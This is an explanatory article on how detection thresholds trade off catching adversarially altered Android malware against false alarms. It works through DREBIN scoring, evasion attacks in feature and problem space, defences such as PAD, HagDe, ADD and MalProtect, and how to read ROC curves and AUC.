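# Detection and false-positive rates across thresholds in defences against adversarial malware

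## Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Adversarial malware is malicious software altered so that a machine-learning detector classes it as harmless. The alteration leaves the harmful behaviour in place, so an app that secretly sent text messages to a premium-rate number still sends them. A defence against adversarial malware is a detector, or an addition to one, intended to catch both the altered versions and the originals. It gives each file a score and flags the file if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can change. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms on harmless files. A claim such as "detects 90% of attacked malware" therefore means little without the threshold used and the number of harmless files flagged at that threshold.

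Much of the research concerns Android, the most widely used operating system for phones. Android malware can run up premium-rate charges, lock the phone for ransom, or intercept the codes that banks send to confirm transfers. Conventional antivirus scanners look for signatures, which are byte patterns known from earlier samples. Arp (2019), in *Efficient and Explainable Detection of Mobile Malware with Machine Learning*, notes that malware writers can often evade these scanners by repackaging the same malicious code inside a different legitimate app. A machine-learning model can recognise a variant that has no signature yet because it has learned general patterns from many examples, and adversarial malware attacks those learned patterns.

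DREBIN and AndroZoo come up throughout this literature. DREBIN is both a public dataset of Android malware and a detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built and tested in *Drebin*. The detector's features have stayed in use longer than the detector itself, and McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, still call them the de facto standard in the field. AndroZoo is a growing repository that currently holds more than 27 million Android apps from Google Play and other sources. Researchers select their own apps from it, so two papers that use AndroZoo may have no apps in common.

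### From an app to a score

An Android app is packaged as an archive called an APK file. DREBIN reads the archive's manifest, which declares what the app needs from the phone, and its dex code, which is the compiled program. DREBIN uses static analysis, which means it does not run the app, so it cannot analyse code that the app downloads or decrypts later.

DREBIN collects eight groups of text strings from the two files. The manifest supplies the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for, such as the one Android broadcasts when the phone has finished starting up. The code supplies calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that are common in malware, and network addresses. Arp and colleagues found roughly 545,000 different strings in their data. Each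 string is a feature with its own position in the app's feature vector, a list of zeros and ones. The entry is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. Nearly all the entries for any one app are 0.

A learning algorithm then takes the vectors of many apps with known labels and works out a weight for every feature. DREBIN uses a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates malware from benign apps with the widest margin. A positive weight counts towards malware and a negative weight counts against it. The score of an app with features x₁, …, x_d (each 0 or 1) is the weighted sum

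s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

which comes down to adding up the weights of the strings that the app contains. In a malware family named FakeInstaller, whose members send expensive text messages, the five features that contributed most were a suspicious call to send a text (1.12), the permission to send texts (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), a protected text-sending call (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). An app with all five gets about 3.55 from them alone, before its other features push the total up or down.

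The threshold is applied only after this sum is computed. Arp and colleagues flag an app when its score exceeds a value t. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write the same detector with an extra constant b and flag an app when w·x + b ≥ 0. The two forms are equivalent when t = −b, except for apps that score exactly t, which only the second form flags. In the 2019 dissertation, Arp leaves b out of the training and sets it by hand afterwards to calibrate the detector. The weights rank the files from least to most suspicious, and the threshold sets the point in that ranking where flagging starts, so it can be moved without retraining.

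DREBIN's sums have no fixed range, while other models, such as neural networks, often produce scores between 0 and 1. This difference in scale does not affect what follows, because applying the same increasing function to every score and to τ leaves every file's verdict unchanged. However, a threshold of 0.5 on one detector is not comparable to a threshold of 0.5 on another.

### Changing the app and changing its numbers

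An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model gets it wrong. For a malware detector, this is a malicious app that an attacker has changed to bring its score below τ. If the score is linear, the attacker can lower it by adding features with negative weights or removing features with positive ones. Demontis and colleagues found that, in the worst case, changing a single feature lowered the ordinary DREBIN classifier's score by about 2.5 on average.

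Researchers carry out such attacks in two quite different ways. In a feature-space attack they take the vector x and edit it directly. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set this out as an optimisation problem. For a detector with only two classes it amounts to finding the change δ that makes

s(x + δ) as small as possible, subject to δ satisfying a set of constraints Ω.

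The constraints might limit how many features can change, or allow features to be added but not removed. The attack succeeds when the score falls on the benign side of the threshold τ. An attacker can also require a safety margin, and count the attack as a success only when the score is at least κ below the threshold. If τ is later lowered, a small drop is enough to catch an altered file that scored just below it, but catching one with a wide margin takes a larger drop.

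In a problem-space attack, the researchers change a real app, which must still install and run, then extract its features and score it. This is much more work than a feature-space attack, which changes only the numerical feature values. He, Cavallaro and Ji (2025), in *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems*, point to the time it takes to decompile and rebuild each APK file.

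In general, an attacker cannot find the best vector first and then build an app to match it, because the extraction step that turns an app into a vector discards information and has no inverse. Different apps can share a vector, and some vectors belong to no working app. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For example, removing the permission to send texts changes a 1 to a 0 in the vector, but an app that makes its money from premium-rate texts can no longer do so without that permission. Additions are easier, since an app can carry code or permissions it does not need, but code inserted for one feature tends to bring other features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, and they may raise the score again.

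Their paper also sets four conditions for a realistic problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically with the means available; the malicious behaviour must survive; the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it; and the changes must withstand preprocessing that involves no machine learning. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on the last condition because it only added entries to the manifest, and a defender can find and remove permissions that the app never uses.

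A feature-space test can understate or overstate a detector's robustness. As *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) points out, nobody can run a feature vector, so the test may count evasions by "apps" that could not exist, making the detection rate too low. But feature-space tests usually keep the altered vector close to the original, while He and colleagues observe that rewritten apps can end up far from the originals, so a detector that withstands small edits may look safer than it is. The organisers of ELLIS's 2025 *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* dealt with this by testing robustness to feature-space attacks and to rewritten apps separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) adds that the competition's benchmark also limits false alarms to 1% of benign files.

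### Four outcomes, two rates

A detector with a fixed threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, and there are four ways for that answer to turn out. A malicious file that the detector flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it lets through is a false negative (FN). A benign file that it flags is a false positive (FP), the ordinary false alarm, and one that it lets through is a true negative (TN). Two ratios of these counts carry most of the information:

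detection rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN) = malware with a score ≥ τ / all malware

false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) = benign files with a score ≥ τ / all benign files

Each rate is calculated over only one class of file. The FPR is the share of benign files flagged as malware, not the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how common malware is. Raising the threshold τ can lower either rate but never raise it.

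An operating point is a choice of τ together with the detection rate and FPR it gives. The original DREBIN paper's main result is a detection rate of 94% at an FPR of 1%, measured on malware as collected, with no attacker modifying it. At the same FPR, the older methods it was compared with detected between 10% and 50%. Neither rate is useful without the other, since a detector that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%.

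The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows all the operating points at once. To draw it, one scores the test files once, computes both rates at many values of τ (a threshold sweep), and plots each pair with FPR on the horizontal axis and detection rate on the vertical axis. The curve begins at the bottom left, where τ is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A detector with random scores would flag about the same share of both classes at any threshold, so its curve would roughly follow the diagonal. A good detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge.

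### An example by hand

In this example, a detector scores ten benign apps and five malicious ones, and flags any app that scores τ or higher. The benign apps score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. The malicious apps as collected, called clean malware, score 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97. An attacker then alters these five apps, and the attacked versions score 0.25, 0.40, 0.52, 0.65 and 0.88.

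At τ = 0.5 the detector flags two benign apps, scoring 0.55 and 0.70, so the FPR is 2/10. It flags all five unmodified malicious apps. It also flags three of the attacked versions but misses the two scoring 0.25 and 0.40. Repeating the count at two other thresholds completes the table.

| Threshold τ | FPR | Detection rate, clean malware | Detection rate, attacked malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4/10 = 40% | 5/5 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
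| 0.5 | 2/10 = 20% | 5/5 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.8 | 0/10 = 0% | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 halves the false alarms but lets one more of the five attacked malicious apps through. Someone who tested only on clean malware would not see this loss and would choose 0.5, because the change doesn't reduce detection of clean malware. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the remaining false alarms, but four of the five attacked apps then escape.

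These three thresholds are not the best available. A verdict changes only when τ passes a score, so twenty different scores allow twenty-one distinct settings, few enough to try them all. Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.75 keeps the FPR at zero and raises detection of clean malware from 60% to 80%. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25 adds no false alarms to the existing four, and the detector catches all five attacked apps instead of four. With the best threshold at each FPR, the detector catches 80% of clean malware with no false alarms and 100% at an FPR of 10%. Detection of attacked apps rises from 20% to 40, 60, 80 and 100% as the FPR rises from 0 to 10, 20, 30 and 40%.

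The attacker changed the malware but not the benign apps, so each threshold has one false-positive rate and two detection rates, one for the original malware and one for the modified malware. Plotting detection against the false-positive rate gives two curves, which are 60 percentage points apart at a false-positive rate of 10% and meet at 40%.

Ten benign apps are too few to measure an FPR of 1%, the level at which Demontis and colleagues compared detectors, but their results show the same pattern. On clean malware, their best detector caught more than 96%, and the ordinary DREBIN classifier did only slightly worse. A hardened version, which limits how much weight any one feature can carry, did marginally worse than the ordinary one. They then simulated an attacker who knew the classifier completely. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after changes to two features per app,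 while the hardened version's fell to the same level only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen changes against two is nearer seven and a half.

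## What the threshold controls in different defences

In the worked example, the detector gave each file one score and treated any file that reached τ as malware. In many defences against adversarial malware, the score may instead measure signs of tampering, or how closely an upload resembles earlier ones. A file that crosses τ may go to an analyst, or the uploader may lose their account. A threshold "set at 5%" can therefore mean that 5% of benign files cross it, or 5% of all files, or 5% of the benign files that another model has already passed.

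### A hardened classifier

A hardened classifier uses the same arrangement as the worked example, and detections and false positives have the same meaning. Hardening changes only how the model computes the score. Demontis and colleagues hardened a classifier by limiting the weight of each feature. In adversarial training, developers alter malware so that the current model misclassifies it, then train the model to classify the altered versions as malicious too.

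In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained several neural networks of the same size on DREBIN's 5,560 malicious apps and 42,333 benign apps from AndroZoo. The plain network missed 3.64% of unaltered malware and flagged 0.45% of benign apps. A network adversarially trained on a mixture of attacks missed 1.73% and flagged 3.11%. On the Malscan dataset, the same training cut the share of malware missed from 1.87% to 0.39% but raised the false-positive rate from 2.73% to 8.84%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure altering only malware, which makes the network more likely to classify apps as malicious.

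Lowering the plain network's threshold would also produce fewer misses and more false alarms. Since these figures give only one operating point per network, one cannot tell whether adversarial training made the network worse at ranking clean files or raised its scores while leaving the ranking about as good. One could check by setting each network's threshold to flag 1% of benign apps and comparing the detection rates. The same adjustment matters for results under attack, because a network that flags 8.84% of benign apps has an advantage in detection over one that flags 2.73%.

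### A secondary detector that withholds verdicts: PAD

Li and colleagues' own defence, PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection), has two models. The malware classifier, f, calls a file benign or malicious. The secondary detector, g, scores the same feature vector for signs of tampering, and τ applies to g's score. The two outputs combine as follows:

- If g's score is at or below τ, f's verdict stands.
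- If g's score is above τ and f says malicious, the verdict is malicious.
- If g's score is above τ and f says benign, the verdict is "not sure", and the file needs further analysis.

Crossing τ can therefore only change a benign verdict to "not sure". A benign app that ends up with that verdict is not a false positive in the usual sense, because nobody has called it malware, but somebody still has to deal with it.

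The secondary detector is a neural network that learns to tell ordinary feature vectors from noisy ones, in which at least half the entries, picked at random, are set to their maximum value. Li and colleagues also train both models on attacks that try to fool both at once. They set τ to reject the 1, 5 or 10% of validation files with the highest g scores. These percentages include both malicious and benign files, so they are rejection rates, not FPRs.

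They then measured accuracy, the share of files with a correct verdict, and F1 on clean test files from the DREBIN dataset. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

so true negatives play no part in it. The last column below is an estimate worked back from the other figures.

| Files rejected (validation set) | Accuracy | F1 | Malware caught by f and still counted |
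|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.63% | 90.43% | 1,073 |
| 1% | 97.79% | 90.82% | about 1,040 |
| 5% | 97.99% | 88.61% | about 710 |
| 10% | 98.14% | 79.54% | about 310 |

Accuracy rises while F1 falls sharply because of which files g rejects. For this test, Li and colleagues left out every file that g rejected, including malware that f had already detected, instead of applying the three-way rule.

About 12% of the dataset is malware, so the test set has roughly 1,100 malicious and 8,480 benign apps. With no rejection, f catches 1,073 of the malicious apps, misses 27 and raises 200 false alarms, for a total of 227 errors. If g rejects 10% of the test files, as it did on the validation set, about 8,620 remain. An accuracy of 98.14% means about 160 errors among them, and an F1 of 79.54% with 160 errors requires about 312 true positives. So about 760 of the roughly 960 rejected files would be malware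 that f had correctly identified.

Errors fell by about 30%, from 227 to 160, and accuracy rose because most of the remaining files are correctly classified benign apps. F1 fell because it depends on the balance between true positives and errors, and true positives fell by about 70%.

Li and colleagues explain that training against attacks on both models made g score ordinary malware higher than benign apps, so a stricter τ removes malware first, which agrees with the estimate. They add that the remaining malware looks more like benign software and that f misclassifies it. However, leaving files out cannot create new misses, so at most 27 of the 160 errors are misses and at least 133 are false alarms. Precision fell from 84% to about 70% or lower because the stricter τ removed most of the correct alarms but left most of the false ones.

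Under the three-way rule, the malware that f had caught would have kept its malicious verdict, and F1 would not have fallen so sharply. The fall comes mostly from how the test counts rejected files. Another secondary detector in the same comparison gives the network an extra output class for adversarial files. Its F1 rises from 97.20% to 97.93% as rejection goes from 1% to 10%, as it should when the rejected files include many that the classifier gets wrong.

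Li and colleagues do not state how they count a rejected file when the malware has been attacked, but they appear to count it as detected. KDE, one of the defences they tested, adds a secondary detector to the plain network without changing the network itself. The MaxMA attack reduces the plain network's accuracy on malware to 0%. Under an oblivious version of essentially the same attack, the network with KDE scores 96.46%. The network itself classifies these files as benign, so nearly all of the correct answers must be rejections by the secondary detector.

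Rejected malware seems to count as detected when an attacker has modified it, but to be left out of the count when it is unaltered. The plain network detects 96.36% of unaltered malware, and the combination with KDE scores 96.28%. If rejections counted as detections, adding KDE could not lower the figure. Rejected benign files do not appear as false alarms in either case. A fair comparison would count a rejected benign file as a false alarm wherever a rejected malicious file counts as a detection.

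### A secondary detector in front of the classifier: HagDe

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) check for tampering before the malware detector sees the file. Their system, HagDe, relies on attackers usually stopping once they get a benign verdict, which leaves the altered file only just on the benign side of the boundary. A small change in the right direction is then enough to move it back across.

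HagDe first trains a small neural network to imitate the malware detector, because the method needs gradients, which a detector built from decision trees does not provide. It then changes each file's feature vector in 15 small steps, each in the direction that most weakens the imitation network's original verdict. After each step it records the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from that verdict. The loss tends to rise faster for attacked files. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses the sequence of losses to label the file adversarial or normal. Files labelled normal go on to the malware detector.

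"Normal" here includes unaltered malware as well as benign apps. A detection is an attacked file that HagDe labels adversarial, and a false positive is any unaltered file that it labels adversarial. Some of these false positives are malware, so blocking those files does no harm.

A random forest has a natural threshold, the share of trees that must vote "adversarial". Zhang and colleagues don't report sweeping it, though doing so would be easy. They vary the number and size of the steps, but those settings change the scores, so each combination would have its own ROC curve. Of the methods they compare, only feature squeezing uses a cut-off directly. It simplifies the input, measures how much the model's prediction changes, and compares that change with the cut-off.

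The HagDe paper reports no false-positive rate (FPR), but it can be estimated from the precision and recall (the detection rate), which both average 93.1% over 15 combinations of attack and malware detector. The test data held equal numbers of adversarial and normal files. With 1,000 of each, a recall of 93.1% means 931 correct alarms, and a precision of 93.1% means 1,000 alarms in total. The other 69 alarms are false, so the FPR is about 7%. The normal files were not all benign apps, so the rate on benign apps alone could be higher or lower.

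An FPR of 7% is far above the 1% at which the original DREBIN evaluation and the ELSA competition compared detectors, and without a threshold sweep we can't tell how many attacked files HagDe would catch at 1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an F1 of about 0.9 on a balanced dataset is not enough to deal with false positives on an unbalanced one. When their test contained no adversarial files, the malware detector did slightly better without HagDe.

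They also examined 40 of the false positives. One was a security app that requested 45 permissions, far more than most benign apps do. Apps like this are already near the malware detector's boundary, so a method that treats closeness to the boundary as a sign of tampering will tend to flag them.

### A plug-in that re-examines benign verdicts: ADD

ADD, a defence by He et al., accepts an existing classifier's malicious verdicts and checks only the files it labels benign, because an attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless gains nothing from a malicious verdict. ADD computes a second score for each of these files and changes the verdict to malicious if the score exceeds a threshold, T. Otherwise the verdict stays benign, since ADD has no "not sure" option.

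The score measures how badly the features that attackers can change without breaking an app fit with the features they cannot change. He et al. give the example of spyware that poses as a music app, where the GPS and camera permissions that an attacker adds to lower the malware score don't fit with the app's name and audio functions. To find out which features attackers can change, they applied the known kinds of modification to two nearly empty apps and noted which features changed. Only 226 of the 10,000 features in their version of DREBIN did.

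Two neural networks turn the changeable and unchangeable features into two lists of 32 numbers each, and the distance between the lists is the score. Training lowers the distance for benign apps, raises it for ordinary malware and raises it further for imitation attacks. He et al. create these imitations by randomly changing the 226 features of a malware vector until the original classifier classifies it as benign.

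Because ADD can only turn benign verdicts into malicious ones, it can never lower the detection rate, and it can never remove a false alarm that the original classifier has raised. He and colleagues define two rates for what it adds:

TNIR (true negative influence rate) = true negatives that ADD turns into alarms / all true negatives

FNIR (false negative influence rate) = missed malware that ADD recovers / all missed malware

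Both rates start from the original classifier's verdicts. A true negative is a benign app that the classifier labelled benign, and "missed malware" is clean malware (malware without adversarial changes) that it labelled benign.

To choose T, He and colleagues use a calibration set of benign apps and clean malware, separate from the training and test data. It contains no attacked malware, since they assume that a defender has none. The defender first chooses a limit K for the TNIR, such as 5%. The procedure is then:

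1. Run the original classifier on the calibration set. Keep the true negatives and the missed malware, and ignore every file that the classifier flagged.
2. Take the two networks as they stood after one round of training, and compute ADD's score for every file kept.
3. Set T so that K% of the true negatives score above it.
4. Compute the FNIR at this T.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each later round of training, up to 50 in all, and keep the networks and the T from the round with the highest FNIR.

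Suppose there are 1,000 true negatives and 40 missed malicious apps, and K is 5%. After one round of training, the procedure sets T just below the 50th-highest score among the true negatives. If 20 of the missed apps score above T, the FNIR is 50%. If 26 of the 40 score above T after a later round, the FNIR is 65%, and the procedure ranks that round higher.

The published pseudocode needs two corrections before reimplementation. It sets T at the "K percentile" of the true negatives' scores. Taken literally, this would raise an alarm on 95% of them when K is 5, so the intended threshold must be the one that leaves K% of the scores above it. The pseudocode also computes the FNIR from the true negatives' scores, but it should use the scores of the missed malware.

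Within any one training round, K alone determines T. The FNIR is used only to choose which round to keep, although He and colleagues describe the procedure as choosing the threshold that maximises the FNIR. The FNIR is measured on malware that nobody has altered to evade detection. The best round for ordinary missed malware may not be the best for attacked malware, but a defender with no attacked samples has little else on which to base the choice.

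The TNIR is not the FPR of the whole system. Let FPR_f be the false-positive rate of the original classifier, and take B benign files. The classifier flags FPR_f × B of them. The other (1 − FPR_f) × B are true negatives, and ADD turns a share TNIR of these into alarms. Adding the two groups and dividing by B gives

total FPR = FPR_f + (1 − FPR_f) × TNIR

With an FPR_f of 1% and a TNIR of 5%, the total false-positive rate is 1% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95%. Out of 10,000 benign files, the classifier flags 100 and ADD flags another 495, so ADD increases the number of false alarms almost sixfold. At a TNIR of 1%, the total is 1.99%, about twice the classifier's rate alone.

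Clean malware follows the same pattern:

total detection rate = TPR_f + (1 − TPR_f) × FNIR

where TPR_f is the original classifier's detection rate. If the classifier catches 80% and the FNIR is 50%, the total is 90%. An FNIR of 50% is worth less when the classifier is already good: at a TPR_f of 98%, it adds a single percentage point.

For attacked malware, He and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that ADD stops. This share excludes attacked files that the original classifier still caught, so it is not the detection rate for all attacked files. If an attack fools the classifier in 60% of cases and ADD stops 95% of those, 3% of the attacked files get through, and the overall detection rate is 97%.

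ADD and PAD are more alike than their descriptions suggest, since in both a second score matters only when the classifier has labelled a file benign. But 5% means different things in the two. PAD's 5% is a share of all files, and on DREBIN most of the rejected files seem to be malware that the classifier had already caught. By the estimate above, these made up about 360 of the roughly 480 rejected test files, leaving about 120 others. ADD's 5% is a TNIR, which on the same test set would turn about 410 benign apps into alarms.

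### Stateful defences that watch queries

All the scores so far depend only on the file itself. A stateful defence also keeps a record of submissions and looks for query attacks in progress. In a query attack, an attacker submits a malicious file to an online detector, then keeps changing it slightly and resubmitting it until the verdict is benign. Each variant may look unremarkable alone, but the series of near-copies can reveal the attack.

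Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, describe several earlier methods, most of which come from other fields such as image recognition. They differ in what they compare and in what an alarm leads to:

- Stateful Detection, by Chen and colleagues, measures the average distance between a new query and its nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries. If the distance is below a threshold, the system cancels the account and clears the record.
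- Blacklight, by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind PAD), compares queries from all accounts and raises an alarm when several are too close together.
- PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, assumes that the distances between honest queries follow a normal distribution and raises an alarm when a statistical test finds that they do not.
- A method by Kariyappa and colleagues looks for queries unlike the model's training data and answers them with inconsistent labels, so that the attacker learns little from them.

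In Stateful Detection and Blacklight, a lower distance is more suspicious, so raising the distance threshold produces more alarms. By convention, a higher score indicates a more suspicious input, so one has to negate the distance before drawing a curve.

MalProtect, Rashid and Such's own defence, is designed for malware detectors. It adds each new query to a record of recent queries from all users and drops the oldest ones when the record is full. Several "threat indicators" then each score the record between 0 and 1, using measures such as the distances between queries, the features that queries share, and how badly an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) reproduces the queries. A decision model that has learned how much weight to give each indicator uses the scores to predict whether an attack is under way, so nobody has to set a separate threshold for each indicator.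 If the model predicts an attack, MalProtect takes defensive action. Otherwise, the malware classifier answers the query as usual.

The positive class here is attacks, not malware in general. The stateful defence counts someone who uploads an ordinary malicious file once as an honest user, and the classifier behind it has to catch the file. A false positive is an alarm about honest queries. A developer who checks ten successive builds of the same app might cause one, since the builds are near-copies. Under Stateful Detection, that developer would lose their account. MalProtect pools all users' queries so that an attacker cannot escape notice by using many accounts, but an attacker's queries could then trigger an alarm on somebody else's upload.

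A detection rate for such a defence needs a unit, which can be attacks or queries. Suppose an attacker sends 200 variants of a file and the 150th sets off an alarm. The defence detected one attack out of one, but it flagged one query out of 200, or more if it went on flagging. If the 120th variant had already received a benign verdict, the attack succeeded even though the defence detected it. The FPR is ambiguous in the same way, since its denominator can be honest queries or honest accounts. An account that sends thousands of queries has many more chances of a false alarm than one that sends a single file.

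Rashid and Such focus instead on how often attacks end in evasion, and report that MalProtect lowers this rate by more than 80%. This measure avoids the problem of late alarms, but it should be reported alongside the number of false alarms on legitimate traffic. Short attacks are also difficult for this design, because a few queries scattered through a busy service's record give it little to detect. He et al. allowed their attackers only ten queries per file, and the strongest attack still succeeded in 64% to 95% of cases against classifiers with no added defence.

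### Two thresholds and a middle band

A defence can put two thresholds on one score instead of adding a second score. It labels files at or above the upper threshold as malware and files below the lower one as benign, and sends the rest for slower, more thorough analysis.

In *Don't Trust Us*, Massidda, Soi and Giacinto (2026) use a support vector machine on DREBIN's features to decide the clear cases and defer the uncertain ones to dynamic analysis, which runs the app in an isolated environment (a sandbox) and records its behaviour. Their main concern is privacy, and the sandbox contains no real user's data. On apps from 2024 and 2025, with a time-aware split, the first stage reached an F1 of 0.87 and deferred 6.7% of the test files.

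As with PAD, the result depends on how deferred files are counted. In the worked example, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, six of the ten benign apps score below 0.3 and four fall in the middle band between the thresholds. Three of the five clean malicious apps score above 0.8 and two fall in the band. Of the five attacked versions, one scores above 0.8, three fall in the band, and one, with a score of 0.25, passes as benign.

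| How deferred files count | FPR | Detection rate, clean malware | Detection rate, attacked malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| As benign | 0/10 = 0% | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |
| As alarms | 4/10 = 40% | 5/5 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Left out | 0/6 = 0% | 3/3 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| As alarms if malicious, ignored if benign | 0/10 = 0% | 5/5 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |

Counting the deferred files as benign gives the same rates as a single threshold at 0.8, and counting them as alarms gives the same rates as a single threshold at 0.3. Both are legitimate operating points on the same curve. The last row combines the detection rates at 0.3 with the FPR at 0.8, which no single threshold on these scores can achieve. A paper reports nearly the same combination when it counts rejected malware as detected but leaves rejected benign files out of its FPR.

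Only the second analysis can settle what the deferred files are worth. For benign files,

total FPR = share at or above the upper threshold + share deferred × FPR of the second analysis on deferred files

and the total detection rate has the same form. If the sandbox wrongly condemns one of the four deferred benign apps and recognises two of the three deferred attacked ones, the whole system has an FPR of 10% and catches 3/5 = 60% of the attacked malware. ADD's formula is a special case of this one, in which the second stage re-examines every file below the upper threshold.

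Error rates for the second analysis need to be measured on the deferred files, because these were hard for the first stage to classify and rates measured on ordinary files may be too optimistic. Massidda and colleagues note that a sandbox can fail because some malware detects that it is running in an emulator and hides its behaviour, although newer sandboxes imitate real phones more closely.

A middle band also misses any attacked file that scores below it, such as the app in the example that scored 0.25 and never reached the sandbox. An attacker who knows the lower threshold can keep changing a file until it scores below it. Widening the band to stop this sends more benign apps to the slower analysis.

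## How to read the curves

A threshold sweep produces a table in which each row gives a threshold τ, the false-positive rate at τ, and the detection rate for each set of malware. Researchers plot these results in two ways. One plot puts τ on the horizontal axis and draws a line for each rate. The other, the ROC curve, plots detection rate against false-positive rate and doesn't show τ. Some papers publish neither plot. *On building machine learning pipelines for Android malware detection* (2023), a survey, notes that some papers give ROC curves and a few give the area under them.

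### Two plots of one sweep

In the worked example with ten benign and five malicious apps, the plot against τ has one line each for benign apps, clean malware and attacked malware. All three lines start at 100% on the left, where τ is below every score, and fall to 0% on the right.

This plot helps an operator set up a single detector because it shows how much a small change in τ matters. The false-positive line is flat between 0.55 and 0.70 because no benign app scores in that range, so moving τ within it doesn't change the number of false alarms. The plot is of little use for comparing two detectors, since a score of 0.5 can mean different things on each.

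To convert these curves into an ROC curve, one reads the false-positive rate and the detection rate at each threshold τ and plots them as a point. At τ = 0.5, the point is (20%, 100%) for clean malware and (20%, 60%) for attacked malware. *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis for Malware Detection* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a threshold that catches 7 of 10 positives and wrongly flags 2 of 10 negatives produces the point (0.2, 0.7).

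An ROC curve can't be converted back into curves of detection and false-positive rates against the threshold τ, because its points don't include τ. To use a published operating point, a reader needs both its threshold and the same trained model.

A given τ has the same false-positive rate on the clean and attacked curves, so the vertical gap between them is the detection lost to the attack at a fixed threshold. The horizontal gap is the increase in false-positive rate needed to recover that detection. In the example, catching all the malware after the attacker has altered it requires a false-positive rate 30 percentage points higher than before the attack.

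### Steps, flat stretches and crossings

An ROC curve is easiest to understand by following τ as it drops from above every score, passing one file at a time in ranked order. Each malicious file moves the curve up by one divided by the number of malicious files, and each benign file moves it right by one divided by the number of benign files. For clean malware in the example, the curve goes up four steps of 20 points, right by 10 points when τ passes the benign app at 0.70, up once more at 0.60, and then right to the end. With thousands of files, the steps are too small to see. Large steps in a published curve mean that the test had few files of one class or that many files had the same score.

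Along a flat stretch, lowering τ adds false alarms and catches nothing more, so the best setting is at the left-hand end. Along a vertical stretch, lowering τ catches more malware at no cost in false alarms, so the best setting is at the top. A long flat stretch at, say, 97% means that the last 3% of the malware scores below a large number of benign files, and the operator would have to accept many false alarms to reach it. (On the plot against τ, a flat stretch only means that no file of that class scores in that range.)

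One detector dominates another if its curve is at or above the other's at every false-positive rate. An operator can then choose the dominant detector without first deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, provided that both curves come from the same test files. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept, because a different detector is better on each side of the crossing. The crossing may be at a false-positive rate too low to see on an ordinary plot.

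### The logarithmic axis

Malware detectors have to operate at false-positive rates below 1%, which a linear axis squeezes into the first millimetre of a plot 10 cm wide. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), most papers that stress low false positives achieve rates between 0.1% and 1%. Antivirus products may need even lower rates. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) puts the tolerable rate at about 0.01% or less, based on discussions with experts in the field.

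Security researchers often draw the false-positive axis on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold change the same width. An axis from 0.01% to 100% covers four tenfold changes, so the range below 1% takes up half the plot.

A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the curve starts at the first false alarm, which is 0.1% in a test with 1,000 benign files and 0.01% in a test with 10,000. The diagonal for random scores becomes a curve that stays near the bottom of the plot for most of its width. The left-hand end is also less reliable than it looks. Going from one false alarm to two covers 7.5 mm of the 10 cm plot, as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, yet it depends on the score of a single file. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) notes that its own curves are less reliable at low false-positive rates and would need significantly more samples there. A confidence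 interval can show how large the uncertainty is.

### Area under the curve

Papers often reduce an ROC curve to the area under it, or AUC:

AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(FPR) dFPR

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The worked example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one malicious and one benign file. The malicious file scores higher in 49 of these pairs without the attack, for an AUC of 0.98, and in 40 with it, for an AUC of 0.80.

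An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the classes perfectly, and random scores give about 0.5. The AUC on attacked malware can fall below 0.5 if the attack pushes most of the malware's scores below those of benign apps. *A Comparison of Static, Dynamic, and Hybrid Analysis* notes that reversing the verdicts turns an AUC below 0.5 into one above it. This doesn't help a defender here, because the reversed detector would let unattacked malware through.

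The AUC is the right measure for some jobs, because it measures how well a detector ranks malware above benign files. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* gives the example of analysts with a backlog of files who want the malware ranked near the top.

A detector that raises alarms has to work at low false-positive rates, but the AUC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC, so a detector could miss every malicious file at those rates and still have an AUC of 0.999.

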